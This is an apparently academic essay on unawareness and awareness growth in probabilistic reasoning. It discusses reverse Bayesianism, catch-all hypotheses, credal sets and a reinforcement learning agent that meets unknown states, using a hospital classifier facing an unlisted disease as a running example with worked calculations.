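Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, your partner claims to be working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for you, which had not occurred to you. A party would explain the visit without an affair, so "they are just friends" should become more probable relative to "they are having an affair". Similarly,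 the theory of relativity changed physicists' relative confidence in two claims they already understood, that the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion and that it does not.

The ratios can also change when a new distinction splits old possibilities. Suppose you are wondering whether the foreign-language film at a cinema will be a thriller or a comedy. You then realise that its language might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy language. Because you associate easy language with thrillers, a thriller now seems more likely.

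A defender of the rule could split each change into two steps, where awareness first grows without changing the ratios, and ordinary learning then changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing would prompt the learning step. This seems right, since you observe nothing new after your friend mentions the party. But they accept that the rule may be defensible where the new possibility excludes all the old ones. That would cover D if every patient has exactly one of the four conditions.

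In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) shows that the logical relations between old and new possibilities may not determine how probabilities should change when a possibility is added. In the paper's example, you are staying in a flat with Bob, a tenant, and his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give each of them a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. You should still consider the landlord and Bob equally likely, perhaps at 0.4 each, which leaves 0.2 for the other tenant. The probability that the singer is a tenant then rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

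Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins of this kind show Stonehenge there instead. This case has the same structure as the previous one, with heads in place of the landlord, the lion in place of Bob and Stonehenge in place of the other tenant. But because the coin is fair, heads should stay at 0.5, and Stonehenge should take its probability only from the lion. Treating the two cases alike would wrongly raise the probability of tails to 0.6.

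The hospital faces the same choice. If patients with D used to go elsewhere, D is like the other tenant, and the doctors should lower A, B and C in proportion. If the hospital recorded patients with D as malignant, D is like Stonehenge, and its probability should come out of B alone, which changes the prediction from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.35, 0.1, 0.05). The classifier's outputs look the same in both cases, so the doctors have to find out how the hospital kept its records.

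Mahtani thinks the examples differ because people often have attitudes to possibilities they haven't consciously considered. You would be mildly surprised to discover another tenant on a first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, but astonished to discover one in the small flat of close friends who tell you everything. This difference would be hard to explain if you had no attitude to the possibility beforehand. She leaves open whether this extends to radically new concepts. It may well describe a doctor who has overlooked a familiar disease, but it is harder to apply to a doctor who could not have imagined the disease.

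### A learner that meets unknown states

A system that learns by acting may have to respond to a new situation at once. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, study an agent that repeats a task in episodes of fixed length. For each state it knows about, the agent estimates how much reward it can still earn from there. When it reaches a state it didn't know about, it adds that state to the ones it knows and gives it the average of its existing estimates. If three known states have estimates of 8, 6 and 4, the new one starts at 6. The agent also chooses its first action there by averaging what it has learned about each action in the known states. It corrects the estimates on later visits.

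Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the agent's regret relative to an agent that knows every state and follows the best policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode tends to zero. They adapt a method that assumes the agent knows all the states, and unawareness adds a term of order H²S√T to that method's bound, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and T the number of episodes. Ignoring constants, this term is smaller than the largest possible regret, HT, only when T exceeds (HS)², which is a million episodes for ten steps per episode and 100 states.

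The proof also relies on strong assumptions. It requires that, with high probability, no undiscovered state is worth more than the average known one. Without this "homeland condition", the starting value could be too low, and the agent might neglect a valuable state. Every action in every state must also have some minimum chance of leading to any other state. With ten steps, 10,000 episodes and a guarantee that holds with 85 percent probability, this minimum is 0.3 percent, which gives a state a 95 percent probability of turning up in the first 100 episodes. The agent's exploration bonus also depends on the total number of states, including those it hasn't found, so someone has to supply that number.

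The agent is therefore unaware of particular states, but its designers have already limited how many there are, how good they can be and how long they can stay hidden. It also recognises a new state when it enters one, whereas a classifier gets no signal that a scan shows D. The guarantee concerns total reward, so it allows the agent to learn about a terrible state by entering it, which may be acceptable in a simulation but not when the state is a patient's death.

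### Four answers about unawareness

The doctors now know about D. It is harder to say what the classifier could have expressed before anybody recognised the disease. The work on credal sets and unawareness supports four positions:

- A credal set over a fixed list of outcomes cannot express unawareness.
- A credal set can express it if the list includes a catch-all with an interval of probabilities.
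- A wide credal set does not represent unawareness but is a useful symptom of it.
- Learning with sets is the right way to prepare for data that nobody has seen.

These positions partly answer different questions, so more than one of them can be right.

### The case against a fixed list

The argument against a fixed list is that "A or B or C" keeps a probability of one however wide the credal set is. Based on its probabilities, the classifier should accept any bet that the patient has one of the three conditions, whatever the odds.

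An unaware person would respond differently, because they have no probability for D or for its opposite. Svetlova and van Elst cite the economist Sujoy Mukerji, who wanted to model a person who doubts that he can think of every possible state of the world. A set of priors over a complete list of states can't represent that doubt.

Every formal model has this limitation, since each one has some list of outcomes. Choosing more priors, training more networks or lowering a likelihood threshold can't remove it, because these all change the distributions and not the list of outcomes.

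The same argument applies if we add D in hindsight, with an interval from 0 to 1, to represent the hospital's earlier unawareness. Somebody with that interval has thought of D but knows nothing about how probable it is. Changing the loss from discharging a patient with D could change that person's decision, but it couldn't have affected doctors who had never thought of the disease.

### An interval for "something else"

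People can still suspect that their list is incomplete, a state economists call awareness of unawareness. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson observe that we can often predict that our awareness will grow, though never what we will become aware of. Their main example is solar radiation management, a proposed response to climate change whose consequences on a global scale nobody can yet foresee.

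Schipper gives the example of an urn. A person expects a red ball with probability one half, a blue one with probability one quarter, and a ball of some new colour with probability one quarter. If a green ball turns up, the person divides the last quarter between green and any further new colours. Red and blue keep their probabilities as well as their ratio. A classifier with a catch-all could add D in the same way, by taking D's probability from "something else" and leaving the probabilities of A, B and C unchanged.

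The standard objection to a catch-all is that nobody can know what probability to give it. Its content is only "none of the above", so we can't say how well it fits the evidence. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) rejects this objection. If a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book, and the only kinds of book you can think of are novels and poetry, you have good reason to expect something else, although you can't say what. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may likewise expect that the right theory is not yet on the list.

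De Canson adds that ordinary hypotheses can be as hard to assess as a catch-all. Someone with no training in physics may have heard of two theories of fundamental physics without understanding either. To that person, both are as opaque as "some other theory". If the friend has never talked about novels or poetry, judging which is more likely may be harder than judging whether the book is something else. She also argues that standard Bayesian theory requires a catch-all whether or not awareness grows. A person who can think that a book is a novel or poetry must be able to think that it is neither, and if the two don't cover every possibility, "neither" needs a probability.

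The argument is convincing for people, and it shows that the probability of a catch-all can rest on evidence. If earlier patients often turned out to have an unlisted disease, that is a reason to expect more such cases, and the number of diagnoses that occur only once can be used to estimate their probability. But a classifier has a catch-all only if its designers make its outputs cover "something else", and if they train an output on examples of other things, the classifier may learn to recognise only things similar to those examples.

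An interval seems natural when the evidence is weak. De Canson, who defends the standard theory with exact probabilities, thinks that imprecise probabilities for the catch-all deserve attention. She finds it curious that some philosophers reject catch-alls as too uncertain, yet elsewhere recommend sets of probabilities for that kind of uncertainty. In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015) describe the catch-all by a set of probability assignments, and split it into a new hypothesis and a new catch-all whenever somebody proposes a theory. Romanovskiy prefers their version because he thinks that no definite probability for the catch-all is justified, though he finds no general duty to include a catch-all. However, *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's scheme loses a classical guarantee that beliefs will eventually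 approach the truth, and offers a modified scheme that keeps a version of that guarantee.

Updating the interval causes a further difficulty, because it requires the probability of the evidence if "something else" is true. Suppose the doctors give the catch-all a probability of 0.01, and a scan shows a feature with a probability of 0.02 under the listed diseases. Under an undescribed disease, the feature could have any probability from 0 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability of "something else" then ranges from 0 to

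0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.34.

If the scan shows another independent feature that is equally rare, the upper probability rises to 0.96. Any sufficiently detailed description of a patient is improbable under every listed disease, so the upper probability approaches one even for a patient with an ordinary benign growth.

The doctors can prevent this by limiting how well an unlisted disease could explain the evidence. If they assume an unlisted disease makes the feature at most five times as probable as the listed diseases do, the upper probability after one feature is only about 0.05. But they have to choose the factor of five, and it is hard to see what could justify that number for a disease nobody has described.

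### Discharge or treat, with D on the list

The earlier choice between discharge and treatment shows how an interval affects a decision. Suppose a patient with D loses 100 if discharged and 5 if treated. The table shows the worst expected loss of each action over the credal set, for different intervals for D.

| Interval for D | Discharge | Treat |
|---|---|---|
| D not on the list | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| [0, 0.05], taken from B | 7.4 | 2.6 |
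| [0, 0.05], taken from A, B and C in proportion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| [0, 1] | 100 | 5 |

For example, if we take D's probability from B, the worst case for discharge is the distribution (0.5, 0.35, 0.1, 0.05), with an expected loss of 6 × 0.35 + 3 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.05 = 7.4. The results under the two ways of assigning probability to D differ by less than 0.2, so the dispute over reverse Bayesianism matters much less here than the upper probability of D. Raising that upper probability from 0 to 1 raises the worst-case expected loss for discharge from 2.7 to 100.

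Under the maximin rule, treatment was already the better choice before D was added, and adding D widens the margin. A doctor who averages the three predictions would have discharged the patient before, but giving D a single probability of about 0.003 is enough to change that decision.

A fixed interval can also make the scan irrelevant. Suppose another scan leaves no doubt that the growth is benign, unless the patient has D. If D still has an upper probability of 0.05, the worst expected loss is 5 for discharge and 3.1 for treatment, so the rule recommends treatment. At this upper probability, it recommends treatment whatever the scan shows. It can recommend discharge only for patients whose upper probability of D is below about 0.03. With an interval from 0 to 1 for everyone, the losses under D alone determine the choice. This is a good reason not to use the widest interval just because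 it seems the most honest.

Neither the interval nor the losses came from the classifier. The upper probability of 0.05 could come from multiplying the doctors' guess of 0.01 by their factor of five, and the losses of 100 and 5 come from what they now know about D. If the losses for a patient with D were instead 100 for treatment and 5 for discharge, the same interval of [0, 0.05] would make discharge the cautious choice, with a worst expected loss of 2.8 compared with 7.3 for treatment.

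Before anyone recognised D, the doctors could have entered losses only for "something else", which might include both diseases that need the treatment and diseases that it makes worse. If they had no idea which action was riskier and entered 50 for both, an upper probability of 0.05 would give worst-case losses of 5.1 and 4.8. Treatment would stay ahead by about as much as it did without the catch-all. Economists have built models that assign a utility to consequences nobody can yet describe, but a hospital would still have to decide what that utility should be. A catch-all helps most when people know something about the danger they can't name, such as that patients with unexplained symptoms tend to do badly after discharge.

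### Wide sets as a symptom

A wide credal set may be useful without any of these numbers, because it can prompt a doctor to look again and think of possibilities that aren't on the list. Economists have also modelled unawareness as a source of multiple priors, and in their models the set usually shrinks as awareness grows. On this view, the set's width is related to unawareness, although no member of the set gives the missing outcome any probability.

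The detection results support this position, since credal sets often grow for images from unfamiliar classes. But a set can also be wide because a scan is ambiguous, and it can fail to widen for unfamiliar images, as happened with the credal wrapper on breast ultrasounds. A narrow set is therefore poor evidence that the list of outcomes is complete.

Sometimes even the outcomes of people's decisions don't reveal that their models are wrong. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies people who consider several causal models and act on them. In one example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras. Locals breed the snakes, some escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. None of the governor's models can explain this, so he learns that they were wrong. In another, a tribe performs a ritual before every sunrise, believing that the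 sun would not rise otherwise. They never skip a day, so every sunrise is consistent with their belief.

The hospital could be in the tribe's position. Suppose doctors treat every suspicious growth as malignant and the treatment also cures D. Patients recover, so the records appear to confirm the diagnosis, and new networks trained on those records make similar predictions. Nothing would widen the credal set, and no surprising outcome would lead the doctors to question the list.

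A person who notices that no model fits also needs a replacement. Halpern and colleagues specify in advance what the person would believe after any observation, including one that the person had given probability zero. They treat these beliefs as the analyst's description of how the person would react, not as something the person already has in mind. The analyst must therefore list the possible models beforehand, much as a classifier's designers list the labels.

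### Preparing for data nobody has seen

In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case for learning with sets. They think a system should first be ready for data it cannot see, and should let the available evidence only temper its initial ignorance. They recommend credal sets, probability intervals and random sets (which assign probability to groups of outcomes).

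They argue that a single distribution must divide its probability among individual outcomes even when the evidence supports only a group of them. They also object that an arbitrary prior can bias a Bayesian model for a long time when data are scarce. These are good reasons to use sets to represent ignorance about listed outcomes.

As evidence, they compare four set-based methods with four Bayesian and ensemble methods on CIFAR-10. The set-based methods were generally better at detecting unfamiliar images, and combined high accuracy with more reliable probabilities. But the methods also train their networks differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from using sets. When Wang and colleagues built sets and distributions from identical predictions, neither was better overall. A model can also detect that an image is unfamiliar without having an outcome for what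 it shows.

Their example of an unknown pack of cards, which may have missing cards, duplicates or jokers, shows the limit. A credal set over the 52 standard cards can represent doubt about missing cards and duplicates, because these only change the proportions. It can't represent the possibility of a joker unless somebody adds one to the list. Manchingal and colleagues similarly use prior knowledge to define the task and the space of possible models before learning begins. Their approach can make a system more cautious about new inputs and changed proportions, but they don't explain how a new outcome would enter that space.

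They also acknowledge that working with sets can take a lot of computation, that there is no agreed way to compare the predictions of different methods, and that most of the methods have no guarantee of coverage unless combined with conformal prediction. They say the link between uncertainty and continual learning, in which a model keeps updating as its data change, is an entirely open problem. The hospital would face that problem as soon as it added D to a classifier already in use, with few confirmed cases and years of records that may list the disease under another name.
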